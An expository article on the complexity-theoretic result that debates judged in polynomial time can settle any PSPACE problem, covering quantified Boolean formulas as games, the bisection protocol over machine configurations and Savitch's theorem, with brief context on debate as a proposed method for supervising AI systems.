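# Alternating computation and the PSPACE theorem for debates judged in polynomial time

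## What does the theorem say, and what background does it need?

The PSPACE theorem for debates is a result in computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them. In these debates, two opponents take turns writing short arguments about a yes-or-no question, and a judge with only a modest amount of computing time then reads everything they wrote and names a winner. If both opponents play perfectly, the one defending the correct answer wins, even on questions that, as far as anyone knows, the judge could never settle alone in a reasonable time. For some of these questions, the full justification is an exponentially large tree of arguments and counterarguments, and the judge sees a single branch of it.

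Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, stated the result in roughly these words:

> **Theorem 1.** For every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in a debate of polynomially many moves gives the right answer.

The order of the clauses matters. One picks the problem first and then a single judge, which must handle every question in the problem, however long. If the judge could vary with the question, the theorem would be trivial, since every question has a judge with the correct answer built in.

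### Problems, time and memory

A yes-or-no problem is an infinite family of questions of one kind. For example, "Is 91 prime?" is one question in the problem "Given a whole number, is it prime?" The computer receives each question as a string of symbols, and complexity theorists measure the work of answering it against the string's length, n. When the input is a number, n is how many digits it has, not its value, so one billion written in binary has length 30.

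An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on questions of length n is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have such an algorithm. For n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in a thousandth of a second. An exponential-time algorithm that takes 2^n steps would take the same computer about 40 trillion years.

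NP is the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a short proof, called a *witness*, that a polynomial-time procedure can check. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of deciding whether Facebook has 300 users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every set of 300, but a proposed list of 300 names can be checked quickly by looking up 44,850 pairs. (Strictly, the problem in NP is the general one, where the network and the size of the group are both part of the input.) If no such group exists, there may be no short proof of that.

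PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in n and no limit on time. Unlike time, memory can be reused. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. To decide whether at least k primes lie below 2^n, a machine can check the candidates one at a time, storing only the current candidate, the running count and the scratch work for one primality test. This fits in polynomial memory, even though the loop runs about 2^n times.

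So a machine with polynomial memory can run for exponentially many steps before halting, but no more. A memory of s bits has at most 2^s different contents. A *configuration* is a complete snapshot of a machine at one moment: the contents of its memory, its internal state and the positions of its heads (the parts that read and write). The state and the head positions multiply the number of possible configurations by a comparatively small factor. If each configuration determines the next, a machine that returns to an earlier configuration will repeat the same steps forever. A machine that eventually halts therefore never repeats a configuration, so it must halt within roughly 2^s steps.

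If s is polynomial in n, this puts every PSPACE problem inside EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in at most 2^p(n) steps for some polynomial p.

Irving and colleagues list other kinds of problem in PSPACE: simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps, if the description of its state always stays polynomial in size; exploring an exponentially large tree of polynomial depth; and finding perfect play in any game that must end within polynomially many moves, such as Go with a limit on the number of turns.

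### The debate game

Call the debaters Alice and Bob. Alice always argues for "yes" and Bob always argues for "no". The game runs as follows.

1. Alice, Bob and the judge all receive the question q, of length n.
2. Alice writes a string x₁, Bob answers with a string x₂, Alice writes x₃, and so on for m moves. Each debater sees every earlier move before making the next.
3. The judge, a fixed procedure H, reads q and the whole transcript x₁, …, x_m. It outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins. There are no draws.

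Fixed polynomials in n limit the number of moves, the length of each move and the judge's running time. Nothing limits the computation that Alice and Bob may do between moves. This is deliberate: Irving and colleagues grant the debaters arbitrary computing power so that the judge is the only bottleneck. (Their general version of the game also lets each debater choose an answer at the start. With a yes-or-no question it is simpler to assign the sides.)

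A *winning strategy* is a rule that gives a debater a reply to every situation and wins whatever the opponent does. In a finite two-player game with no draws and no hidden information, exactly one player has a winning strategy. The proof works backward from the end of the debate, where the judge's verdict decides who wins. One move earlier, the player whose turn it is can win if some move leads to a favourable verdict; otherwise, the opponent wins. Repeating this step back to the opening position shows which player has a winning strategy for the whole debate. *Optimal play* means that whoever has a winning strategy follows it. The debate "gives the right answer" if Alice has the winning strategy exactly when the true answer is yes.

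In symbols, Alice can win if and only if

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ ∀x₄ … H(q, x₁, x₂, …, x_m) = 1,

where ∃ stands for "there exists" and ∀ for "for all". There is a first move for Alice such that, for all replies by Bob, there is a further move for Alice, and so on, until the judge rules in her favour. The number of moves determines which problems the game can settle:

| Number of moves | Condition for "yes" | Class of problems |
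|---|---|---|
| none | H(q) = 1 | P |
| 1 | ∃x₁ H(q, x₁) = 1 | NP |
| 2 | ∃x₁ ∀x₂ H(q, x₁, x₂) = 1 | Σ₂P |
| k, the same for all questions | ∃x₁ ∀x₂ … H(q, x₁, …, x_k) = 1 | Σ_kP |
| polynomial in n | ∃x₁ ∀x₂ … H(q, x₁, …, x_m) = 1 | PSPACE |

With no moves, the judge decides alone. With one move, Alice supplies a witness and nobody contradicts her, which is the definition of NP. The classes with a fixed number of moves make up the polynomial hierarchy. Theorem 1 concerns the bottom row, where the number of moves grows with the length of the question.

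Two moves are enough to debate a problem that Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer studied in 1972 and that *Beyond NP* (Fortnow, 2005) describes as apparently outside NP. The problem is to decide whether a Boolean formula, an expression that combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", is minimal, meaning that no shorter formula gives the same result for every assignment of values to the variables. It is hard to see what could serve as a witness for minimality, since there are exponentially many shorter formulas to rule out. In the debate, Alice argues that the formula is minimal. Bob moves first (Alice can be given an empty opening move to keep to the rules) and names a shorter formula that he says is equivalent. Alice replies with one assignment for which the two formulas give different results. The judge evaluates both formulas on that assignment, and Alice wins if the results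 differ.

If the original formula is minimal, every formula Bob could name differs from it on some input, so Alice always has a winning reply. If it is not minimal, Bob can name an equivalent formula, and Alice has no winning reply. The judge thus decides a claim about exponentially many rival formulas by checking only one of them.

Longer debates widen this gap. Suppose Alice and Bob make 20 moves of 50 bits each. The judge reads 1,000 bits, about the length of one long sentence. There are 2^1000 possible debates, a 302-digit number, and the correct answer may depend on how all of them would have turned out. The tree of all possible debates is the *argument tree*, and the transcript is one path through it from the root to a leaf. Alice and Bob have to find the right path, which can take a huge amount of work.

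Debate also treats yes and no answers alike, whereas NP requires short proofs only for yes answers. If a machine solves a problem in polynomial memory, flipping its answer solves the opposite problem, so in PSPACE it makes no difference which side of the question Alice gets. Conversely, no game of this form can settle a problem outside PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory can search the argument tree branch by branch and work out who wins.

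### Which of these classes really differ?

The four main classes form a chain,

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME,

where ⊆ means that every problem in the class on the left also belongs to the class on the right. None of the links is difficult. If a problem is in P, a judge can ignore the witness and work out the answer unaided, so the problem is in NP. If a problem is in NP, a machine can try every possible witness in turn and wipe its memory after each, so polynomial memory is enough. The last link is the count of configurations.

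Proving that the classes are different is very much harder. In this chain, mathematicians have proved only that the two ends differ: P ≠ EXPTIME. The method goes back to Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns in the 1960s. One constructs a problem by simulating every machine that keeps to a given time limit and then giving the opposite answer, so that no such machine can solve it. Since the ends differ, at least one of the three links must be a strict one, with more problems on the right than on the left. Nobody knows which. Most complexity theorists believe that all three are. (Irving and colleagues write that #P, a class of counting problems, is strictly smaller than PSPACE. That is also a belief and not a theorem, and a proof of it would show that P ≠ PSPACE.)

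The link between P and PSPACE matters most for debate, and whether the two are equal was still an open question in early December 2026. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) is the largest recent advance towards separating them. It proves that any computation taking t steps on a multitape Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer, can be redone with memory of about √(t log t). The previous best bound, t/log t, had stood for fifty years. This saving helps to show that memory is powerful, because mathematicians have long known that more memory always allows a machine to solve more problems. If everything achievable in t steps fits into √(t log t) memory, then a machine with slightly more memory than that can solve something that no machine can solve in t steps.

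It follows that some problems solvable in memory proportional to n require almost n² steps. This is still a long way from P ≠ PSPACE, which requires showing that some such problem cannot be solved in n^k steps for any fixed k. Williams notes that reducing the memory from roughly the square root of t to t^ε for every positive ε would be enough. Ben Daniel's *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (November 2026) gives a simulation for randomized and quantum machines, which Williams's method does not cover. Its memory saving is far smaller, and the resulting time bounds barely exceed n.

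AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory in the second half of 2026. In October, OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture that a basic NP problem called 3-SAT requires time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. The refutation does not obviously bring us closer to disproving P ≠ NP, because according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the new algorithm is only slightly faster than exponential and gives nothing new for NP problems such as the travelling salesman.

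Then in November both companies proved that VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for computations made of additions and multiplications. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that researchers had regarded it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the 1970s. After the news, he raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%.

P versus NP remains unsolved, and experts disagree about how close a proof is. Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity on December 3 that he does not expect to see one in his lifetime "by man or machine", because nobody has a good approach. A week earlier, Aaronson (2026) had written in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt a proof was not far off. He had just watched an AI system prove a lower bound on the complexity of matrix multiplication, which he had never expected to be much easier than proving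 P ≠ NP.

A proof that P ≠ NP would also prove that P ≠ PSPACE, because every NP problem is in PSPACE, including any that lie outside P. However, a proof that P ≠ PSPACE could leave P versus NP unresolved.

Theorem 1 holds whether or not PSPACE equals P or NP, but how interesting it is depends on the answers. If P = PSPACE, a polynomial-time judge could decide every problem in PSPACE without the debaters. If NP = PSPACE, Alice could give the judge a witness, and Bob would be unnecessary. The claim that debate is more powerful than a single adviser therefore depends on NP ≠ PSPACE. Hardly anyone in the field doubts this, but it is unproved, and even a proof of P ≠ NP would not establish it.

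### Where the theorem comes from

The mathematics is decades older than its use for AI. Meyer and Stockmeyer's work on minimal formulas in 1972 led them to define the polynomial hierarchy, whose classes each allow a fixed number of alternations between "there exists" and "for all". In 1973 they removed that limit and considered TQBF, the problem of deciding whether a Boolean formula is true when "there exists" or "for all" governs each of its variables. They proved that TQBF is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it belongs to PSPACE and that one can translate every other PSPACE problem into it in polynomial time. Fortnow remarks that they had found a new way to think about memory without realizing it.

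The name "alternation" dates from 1976, when Ashok Chandra and Stockmeyer, and separately Dexter Kozen, presented papers on the idea at the same conference. All three published a joint version in 1981. They defined an alternating Turing machine, in which some steps need only one branch to succeed and others need every branch to succeed, and showed that polynomial-time machines of this kind solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. Alice's moves correspond to the first kind of step and Bob's to the second, so this is essentially the theorem about debates.

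Fortnow described the game explicitly in his 2005 retrospective on Stockmeyer. Two players take turns writing bits for a polynomial number of steps, and then a fixed polynomial-time judge reads the bits and determines the winner. Fortnow noted that deciding whether the first player can force a win is PSPACE-complete. The debate game is the same, except that players write strings instead of single bits. The proof of Theorem 1 in the 2018 paper is therefore two sentences long, and the first cites a textbook.

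Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, applied the theorem to the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to check directly. They proposed training two systems to debate each other in front of a human judge. They matched the rows of the table to training methods. A person who supplies correct answers for a system to copy is like a judge working alone, in P. A person who scores a system's answers is like a judge checking witnesses, in NP. Debate would let the same person judge problems in PSPACE. They called these arguments "analogies only" and did not expect any trainable system to reach all of PSPACE. For human judges, they relied on a different claim, that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, which they thought had to be tested by experiment.

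## How is a quantified Boolean formula a debate?

In the simplest debates to analyse, every move is a single bit and the judge only evaluates a formula. These debates come from TQBF, the problem that Meyer and Stockmeyer took up in 1973. Each question in TQBF is a formula that, read from left to right, specifies who moves at each turn and what the judge checks at the end.

### Clauses, quantifiers and moves

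In the formulas below, ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and", and each variable is either 1 (true) or 0 (false). A *literal* is a variable or its negation, such as y or ¬y. A *clause* is one or more literals joined by ∨, so it is true if at least one of them is true. Each formula consists of clauses joined by ∧, so a single clause with no true literal makes the whole formula false.

Restricting attention to clauses loses nothing. One can rewrite any Boolean formula as clauses of at most three literals by adding extra variables that stand for the values of its parts, and Mennicke (2025), in *Polynomial Space and Games*, observes that the same rewriting works for quantified formulas. (The extra variables go to Alice at the very end, when the earlier moves have already determined the correct values and she only has to write them down.)

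The two quantifiers have a simple meaning when a variable can take only two values:

- ∃x Φ is true if Φ is true for x = 0 **or** for x = 1.
- ∀x Φ is true if Φ is true for x = 0 **and** for x = 1.

A quantified Boolean formula has the form Q₁x₁ Q₂x₂ … Qₙxₙ φ, where each Q is ∃ or ∀ and φ is a Boolean formula in the variables x₁ to xₙ. Every variable has a quantifier, so the formula takes no inputs and is either true or false. TQBF is the problem of deciding which. Each ∃ can be written out as an "or" and each ∀ as an "and", but this doubles the number of copies of φ each time, so a formula with 100 variables would need 2^100 copies.

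In the debate, Alice and Bob choose values for the formula's variables, following the quantifiers from left to right. Alice chooses the value at each ∃, and Bob chooses it at each ∀. Both see all the values chosen so far. Once every variable has a value, the judge evaluates φ, and Alice wins if the result is 1. The judge needs only one pass through the clauses, so it runs in polynomial time. In the notation of the debate game, the question q is the quantified formula, the moves are bits, and H is the procedure that evaluates φ on them. Textbooks call this the formula game. Mennicke fairly introduces it as "a contrived game", but it is simple enough that every step is easy to follow.

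### An example with three variables

Take the formula

∃x ∀y ∃z (x ∨ ¬y) ∧ (y ∨ z) ∧ (¬y ∨ ¬z),

where the quantifiers apply to all three clauses. Alice chooses x, Bob chooses y, and Alice chooses z. There are eight possible debates, which are the eight leaves of the argument tree:

| x | y | z | x ∨ ¬y | y ∨ z | ¬y ∨ ¬z | Judge's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
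| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Alice wins at only three of the eight leaves, so Bob would be more likely to win if both players chose at random. We can find who wins under optimal play by working upward from the leaves.

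The last move is Alice's choice of z. She needs just one good leaf out of two, so a position (x, y) is worth 1 if either value of z gives 1:

- x = 0, y = 0 is worth 1, because she can choose z = 1.
- x = 0, y = 1 is worth 0, because both leaves are 0.
- x = 1, y = 0 is worth 1, because she can choose z = 1.
- x = 1, y = 1 is worth 1, because she can choose z = 0.

One level up, Bob chooses y, and a position is worth 1 only if both of his options are worth 1. After x = 0 he can choose y = 1 and win, so x = 0 is worth 0. After x = 1 both options are worth 1, so x = 1 is worth 1. At the root Alice needs only one option worth 1, and x = 1 is such an option. The formula is therefore true, and Alice wins by choosing x = 1 and then z = ¬y.

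This works because the last two clauses are both true exactly when y and z differ, and Alice can always make them differ by choosing z after seeing y. The clause x ∨ ¬y is false only if x = 0 and y = 1, and her opening move rules that out.

### What changes if Alice has to speak first?

Now keep the same clauses and swap the last two quantifiers:

∃x ∃z ∀y (x ∨ ¬y) ∧ (y ∨ z) ∧ (¬y ∨ ¬z).

The eight leaves have the same values as before, but Alice must now choose both x and z before Bob chooses y. If she chooses z = 0, Bob chooses y = 0 and the clause y ∨ z fails. If she chooses z = 1, he chooses y = 1 and ¬y ∨ ¬z fails. Bob wins whatever x is, so the formula is false. Minea (2019), in *PSPACE-Completeness. Games*, uses only these two clauses as a minimal example, in which "for every x there is a y that differs from it" is true and "there is a y that differs from every x" is false.

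So the order of speaking can decide the debate even when the judge, the clauses and the possible transcripts all stay the same. Speaking later never hurts a player in this game, and it sometimes turns a loss into a win. If Alice can win by choosing z before y, she can also win by choosing z after y, because she can ignore Bob's choice of y and play the same value.

We can also count the rules Alice could use to choose z. In the original order, z can depend on y, so she has four: always 0, always 1, copy y, or negate y. In the swapped order, she has only the two constant rules. *Reintroducing the Second Player in EPR* (2026) makes the same point in the language of logic, where such a rule is called a *Skolem function* if it belongs to the ∃ player and a *Herbrand function* if it belongs to the ∀ player. The order of the quantifiers determines which earlier choices each function can take as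 input.

### Truth means that Alice can win

In the example, the formula was true when Alice had a winning strategy and false when Bob had one. This holds for every quantified Boolean formula Φ:

> If Φ is true, Alice has a winning strategy. If Φ is false, Bob has one.

Exactly one player has a winning strategy, as in any debate with a fixed judge, so it remains to show that the truth value of the formula determines which player has it. The proof again works backward from the end of the debate, this time by induction on the number of quantifiers. Each move removes one quantifier, and the debate is over when none remain. At that point every variable in φ has been replaced by 0 or 1, and the judge's result is the truth value of φ by definition.

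Suppose the claim holds for all formulas with n − 1 quantifiers, and let Φ be a formula with n quantifiers. Suppose also that Φ begins with ∃x. Let Φ₀ be the formula that remains after Alice chooses x = 0, and Φ₁ the formula that remains after she chooses x = 1. Each has n − 1 quantifiers.

- If Φ is true, then by the meaning of ∃ at least one of Φ₀ and Φ₁ is true. Alice chooses the corresponding value of x, and from there she has a winning strategy by assumption.
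- If Φ is false, then Φ₀ and Φ₁ are both false, and Bob has a winning strategy in each. He waits to see what Alice chooses and follows the strategy for the formula that remains.

If Φ begins with ∀x, the same argument works with the players exchanged. If Φ is true, both values of x leave a true formula, so Alice can win whichever value Bob chooses. If Φ is false, at least one value leaves a false formula, and Bob can win by choosing it. This completes the proof.

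*QFUN* (2017), a paper on applying machine learning to quantified formulas, states that the player whose turn it is has a winning move exactly when they have a winning strategy.

The proof assumes that Alice knows which of Φ₀ and Φ₁ is true, because she needs this to make the right opening move. Deciding either formula may be almost as hard as deciding the original one.

### How large is a winning strategy?

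*Symmetries of Quantified Boolean Formulas* (2018) describes a strategy as a tree. Alice's strategy tree has one branch wherever she moves, because the strategy fixes her choice, and two wherever Bob moves, because he may choose either value. The strategy wins if φ is true at the end of every path. In the three-variable example, the tree has two paths, (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), and φ is true at the end of both.

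Each of Bob's variables doubles the number of paths in Alice's winning strategy. If Bob has 50 variables, the strategy has 2^50 paths, about a million billion, and in general she can't list the whole strategy for the judge. *PSPACE-Complete Problems*, a set of lecture notes, asks what short, easily checked evidence for a true quantified formula could look like. There seems to be none, which is one reason people believe NP ≠ PSPACE.

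A strategy with very many paths can still have a short description. "Choose x = 1 and then z = ¬y" is one. To check it, substitute it into the clauses, which gives

(1 ∨ ¬y) ∧ (y ∨ ¬y) ∧ (¬y ∨ y).

The strategy wins if the result is a *tautology*, a formula that is true for all values of its remaining variables, and this one plainly is. Checking for a tautology can be hard with 50 variables left over, but Bob could help by pointing to values that make the formula false. If every true formula had a winning strategy with a short description, two moves would be enough to debate TQBF. Alice would write down her rules, and Bob would try to name a set of replies on which they fail. Since TQBF is PSPACE-complete, all of PSPACE would then fit into Σ₂P, the class of problems that two-move debates can settle. Hardly anyone expects that, which suggests that some true formulas have no winning strategy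 that Alice could describe briefly, even though she can carry one out move by move.

### Evaluating a formula with little memory

A machine can also work out the value of a formula without any debaters, by doing the upward calculation from the leaves. Storing the whole tree would take exponential memory, but this isn't necessary. Beame (2016), in *PSPACE-completeness, Savitch's Theorem*, gives a depth-first procedure, which follows one branch to the bottom before it backs up and tries another. To evaluate the formula from variable i onward:

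1. If every variable has a value, evaluate φ and return the result.
2. Otherwise, set xᵢ = 0 and evaluate the formula from variable i + 1 onward.
3. If xᵢ belongs to Alice and the result was 1, return 1. If xᵢ belongs to Bob and the result was 0, return 0. In either case the other value of xᵢ can't change the answer.
4. Otherwise, set xᵢ = 1, evaluate the formula from variable i + 1 onward again, and return that result.

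On the three-variable example, the procedure starts with x = 0 and visits all four leaves under it before finding that Bob wins. It then sets x = 1. With y = 0, it tries z = 0, which fails, and then z = 1, which succeeds. With y = 1, it succeeds at z = 0 and stops, having visited seven of the eight leaves in total. If it had tried 1 before 0 at each step, it would have visited only three.

At any moment the machine stores the formula, the current values of the variables, the index i and the scratch work for evaluating φ once. It doesn't need a separate record of which branches it has finished, because xᵢ is 0 during the first attempt at that variable and 1 during the second. When the machine backs up, it erases the values of the later variables and reuses their cells. Beame notes that the total memory is linear in the length of the formula. This proves that TQBF is in PSPACE, which allows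 any polynomial amount of memory.

The time is another matter. With n variables there are 2^n leaves, and in the worst case the procedure visits all of them. Good luck with the order of the branches helps only so much. To confirm that a formula is true, the procedure has to visit at least one leaf for every path in a winning strategy. If a formula has 100 variables and 50 of them are Bob's, that is 2^50 leaves, or about 13 days' work for a machine that checks a billion leaves a second. A debate on the same formula has 100 one-bit moves and ends at one leaf. (Why one leaf should be enough for the judge is a question about how the players chose it.)

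*Backdoors for Quantified Boolean Formulas* (Eriksson, Lagerkvist and colleagues, 2026) lists several kinds of formula that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, including those with at most two literals in each clause. The three-variable example is of this kind, so its small size isn't the only reason it is easy to evaluate. No polynomial-time method is known for formulas with three literals in each clause, and finding one would prove that P = PSPACE.

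### Taking turns

The quantifiers in a formula need not alternate. In ∃x ∃z ∀y, Alice moves twice in a row, whereas the debate game has the players take turns. *Dummy variables* fix this. Insert a variable d that appears in none of the clauses:

∃x ∀d ∃z ∀y (x ∨ ¬y) ∧ (y ∨ z) ∧ (¬y ∨ ¬z).

Bob now gets a turn between Alice's two moves, but the value he writes on that turn does not affect the judge's result. The formula is still false, and Bob still wins by copying z. If a formula begins with ∀, adding a dummy ∃ in front gives Alice the opening move. Each original variable needs at most one dummy, so a formula with n variables becomes an alternating debate of at most 2n moves.

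If players may write strings instead of single bits, they don't need dummies between moves, because Alice can choose x and z in one turn. Each block of equal quantifiers then takes one turn, so ∃x ∃z ∀y takes two turns and ∃x ∀y ∃z takes three. Formulas with a fixed number of blocks stay within the polynomial hierarchy, however many variables each block contains.

### When Alice speaks alone

If every quantifier is ∃, Bob has no moves. Alice picks values for all the variables, in any order, and wins if they make φ true. This is SAT, the problem of deciding whether a Boolean formula has a satisfying assignment, and it belongs to NP because her list of n bits is a witness. If every quantifier is ∀, Bob picks all the values, and the formula is true only if φ is a tautology. The three clauses of the example are satisfiable because three of the leaves are true, but they aren't a tautology because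 the other five are false.

For SAT, we only need to know whether a true leaf exists. Once both players have variables, even the exact number of true leaves doesn't determine whether the formula is true. Computational Complexity reported that the algorithm that refuted the exponential-time hypothesis in October 2026 can count the satisfying assignments of a formula with clauses of any fixed length. On the example it would return 3. But ∃x ∀y ∃z and ∃x ∃z ∀y have the same three true leaves, and only one of the two formulas is true.

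The order of moves also keeps a shortcut that works well for SAT from working here. A *backdoor* is a set of variables whose values, once known, make the rest of the formula easy to solve. If a SAT formula has a backdoor of ten variables, one can try all 1,024 combinations of their values and solve an easy formula each time. Eriksson and colleagues describe backdoors as the accepted theoretical explanation for why SAT programs do so much better in practice than the worst case suggests.

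In a quantified formula, some of the ten variables may come late in the debate. Fixing their values at the start would force Alice to announce choices she is entitled to make after hearing from Bob, which is the same mistake as swapping y and z. Eriksson and colleagues proved that evaluating quantified formulas remains as hard as any problem in PSPACE even when a backdoor of some constant size leads to formulas with two literals per clause. If the number of alternations between the players is also fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

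## How can a debate settle an exponentially long computation in polynomially many moves?

A quantified formula translates directly into a debate with one move for each variable. Most problems in PSPACE are instead given as a machine and an input, and the machine may run for 2^100 steps before it answers. If Alice and Bob disagree about the answer, there are too many steps to go through one at a time, but they can narrow the disagreement to a single step in about 100 rounds, and the judge then only has to check that step.

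The debaters use *bisection*. Alice states the machine's configuration halfway through its run, Bob disputes one of the two halves, and they repeat this on the disputed half until a single step remains.

### Claims about configurations

Alice states the machine's configuration at the halfway point, which is a complete snapshot of the machine. Bun (2023), in *Savitch’s Theorem, PSPACE, PSPACE-Completeness*, gives the example of a machine in state q₇ whose head is on the third cell of a tape that holds 10010. The machine may either leave the 0 in that cell alone, move left and enter state q₄, or write a 1, move right and enter state q₃. So the configuration (q₇, 3, 10010) has two possible successors, (q₄, 2, 10010) and (q₃, 4, 10110).

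An ordinary computer is *deterministic*, which means that every configuration has at most one successor. Bun's machine is *nondeterministic*, so it answers yes if at least one of its possible runs ends in a yes. Bisection works for both kinds of machine.

Every claim in the debate has the same form:

> C leads to C′ within 2^k steps.

"Within" allows for shorter runs, including a run of no steps if C and C′ are the same. The question determines the starting configuration, C_start. We can have the machine wipe its memory and return its heads to the left before it answers yes, so there is only one accepting configuration, C_yes. The machine then answers yes exactly when C_start leads to C_yes.

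Let s be the number of bits needed to write down one whole configuration, so there are at most 2^s configurations. The shortest path from C_start to C_yes never visits a configuration twice, because cutting out the loop would make it shorter. Alice can therefore open with the claim that C_start leads to C_yes within 2^s steps, which is true if C_yes can be reached at all.

### The protocol

Suppose the current claim is that C leads to C′ within 2^k steps.

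1. Alice names a configuration M as the midpoint. She thereby claims that C leads to M within 2^(k−1) steps and that M leads to C′ within 2^(k−1) steps.
2. Bob picks one of these two claims to dispute. It becomes the current claim, and k goes down by one.
3. Once k = 0, the judge checks whether C and C′ are equal or the machine can go from C to C′ in one step. If so, Alice wins. Otherwise Bob wins.

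The University of Washington's *Lecture 29* presents the debate as a game played with markers on a map of one-way roads. One player says "I have a path" and the other says "I doubt it". The first player puts a marker on a place the path supposedly goes through, and the second chooses which side of the marker to doubt.

A machine small enough to follow by hand has a number from 1 to 16 as its configuration. In each step, it multiplies the number by 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 17. Starting from 1, it goes through 1, 3, 9, 10, 13, 5, 15 and so on. Alice claims that 1 leads to 15 within four steps, but it takes six.

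Whichever midpoint she names, at least one half of her claim is false. If she names 9, the first half is true, but the second is false because two more steps from 9 take the machine to 13, not 15. If she names 13, the second half is true, because 13 leads to 5 and then to 15, but the first is false because two steps from 1 take the machine to 9, not 13.

Suppose Alice names 13 as the midpoint. Bob disputes that 1 leads to 13 within two steps. Alice names 3 as the new midpoint, and Bob disputes that 3 leads to 13 in one step. The judge multiplies 3 by 3 and gets 9, not 13, so Bob wins.

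### Why the debater with the right answer can win

If the current claim is true, there is a path from C to C′ with at most 2^k steps, and Alice names the configuration in the middle of it (rounding either way if the number of steps is odd). Both halves of her claim are then true, so whichever one Bob disputes, she is again defending a true claim. After the last round, her true claim is about a single step, and the judge rules for her.

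Now suppose the claim is false. Then every M leaves at least one false half, because if both halves were true, joining the two paths would lead from C to C′ within 2^(k−1) + 2^(k−1) = 2^k steps, and the claim would be true. Bob disputes a false half, so Alice is again defending a false claim. After the last round, her claim is about a single step, and the judge can see that it is false.

This completes the proof, whose two cases are not symmetric. To establish a claim, Alice needs both halves to hold, so she has to name a midpoint that survives either challenge. Bob only has to find a fault in one half to refute it.

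Having the right answer isn't enough to win, though. It is true that 1 leads to 13 within four steps, but the only midpoint that works is 9. If Alice carelessly names 10, Bob disputes that 1 leads to 10 within two steps, and she loses a debate she should have won. Bob can throw away a won position too, by disputing the true half. The protocol has no way to go back and try again, so it depends entirely on optimal play. (How much work it takes to find the right midpoint is a separate matter.)

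### What the debate costs

A machine whose configurations are 100 bits long can run for up to 2^100 steps, or about 10^30. The debate lasts 100 rounds, and in each one Alice writes 100 bits and Bob writes one bit to choose the first or second half. The transcript is 10,100 bits, which would fit on a page. In general, a machine with s-bit configurations needs s rounds and a transcript of about s² bits. Doubling the configurations to 200 bits raises the maximum number of steps from 2^100 to 2^200 but makes the transcript only about four times as long.

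The judge only has to read the moves in order and keep track of the two configurations at the ends of the disputed stretch. When these are supposed to be one step apart, it checks them against the machine's rule. A step can change only the state, the cell under each head and the positions of the heads, so the judge checks that these follow the rule and that everything else is unchanged.

This is already a complete proof of Theorem 1. For a problem in PSPACE, s is at most a polynomial in the length of the question, so the number of rounds, the length of each move and the judge's running time are all polynomial. (One can also write the protocol as a quantified formula, which is how TQBF comes to capture every PSPACE problem.)

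A simpler protocol would have only two moves. Alice writes down every step of the computation, and Bob points to one that is wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, call this cross-examination and use it for computations short enough to write out. For a run of 2^100 steps, Alice's move would be impossibly long. There are compromises in between, in which she splits the disputed stretch into more than two pieces each time. For the 100-bit machine they work out as follows:

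| Pieces per round | Rounds | Bits Alice writes in each round | Bits Alice writes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 32 | 20 | 3,100 | 62,000 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 102,300 | about 1 million |
| 2^50 | 2 | about 10^17 | about 2 × 10^17 |

Splitting the run into 32 pieces each round takes a fifth as many rounds as bisection and about six times as many bits, which may be worthwhile if each round is slow. But if the number of rounds is fixed while s grows, Alice has to name exponentially many midpoints at once. Bisection avoids this only because its number of rounds grows with s.

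### Savitch's theorem

Nothing in the proof required a configuration to have only one successor. If the machine is nondeterministic, Alice wins exactly when some path leads to C_yes, and she takes her midpoints from that path. (Random steps are another matter. Irving and colleagues note that their debate about simulations works only for deterministic ones.)

In 1970, Walter Savitch proved that a deterministic machine can solve whatever a nondeterministic machine solves with memory s, using memory proportional to s². (The theorem needs s to be at least about the logarithm of the length of the question.) The proof is the bisection game again, with one machine doing the work of both players. Bun writes it as a procedure called Reach(u, v, i), which determines whether u leads to v within 2^i steps:

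1. If i = 0, check directly whether u and v are equal or one step apart.
2. Otherwise, go through every configuration z in turn. Compute Reach(u, z, i − 1) and then, in the same memory, Reach(z, v, i − 1). If both answers are yes, return yes.
3. If no z has worked, return no.

Where Alice would name one midpoint, the machine tries them all. Where Bob would dispute one half, the machine checks both.

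The memory stays small because the machine can reuse its cells, as a machine does when it evaluates a quantified formula. After finishing the first half, it needs to keep only the yes-or-no answer. If it kept the working for both halves, the memory would double at every level of the recursion, and 100 levels would multiply it by 2^100.

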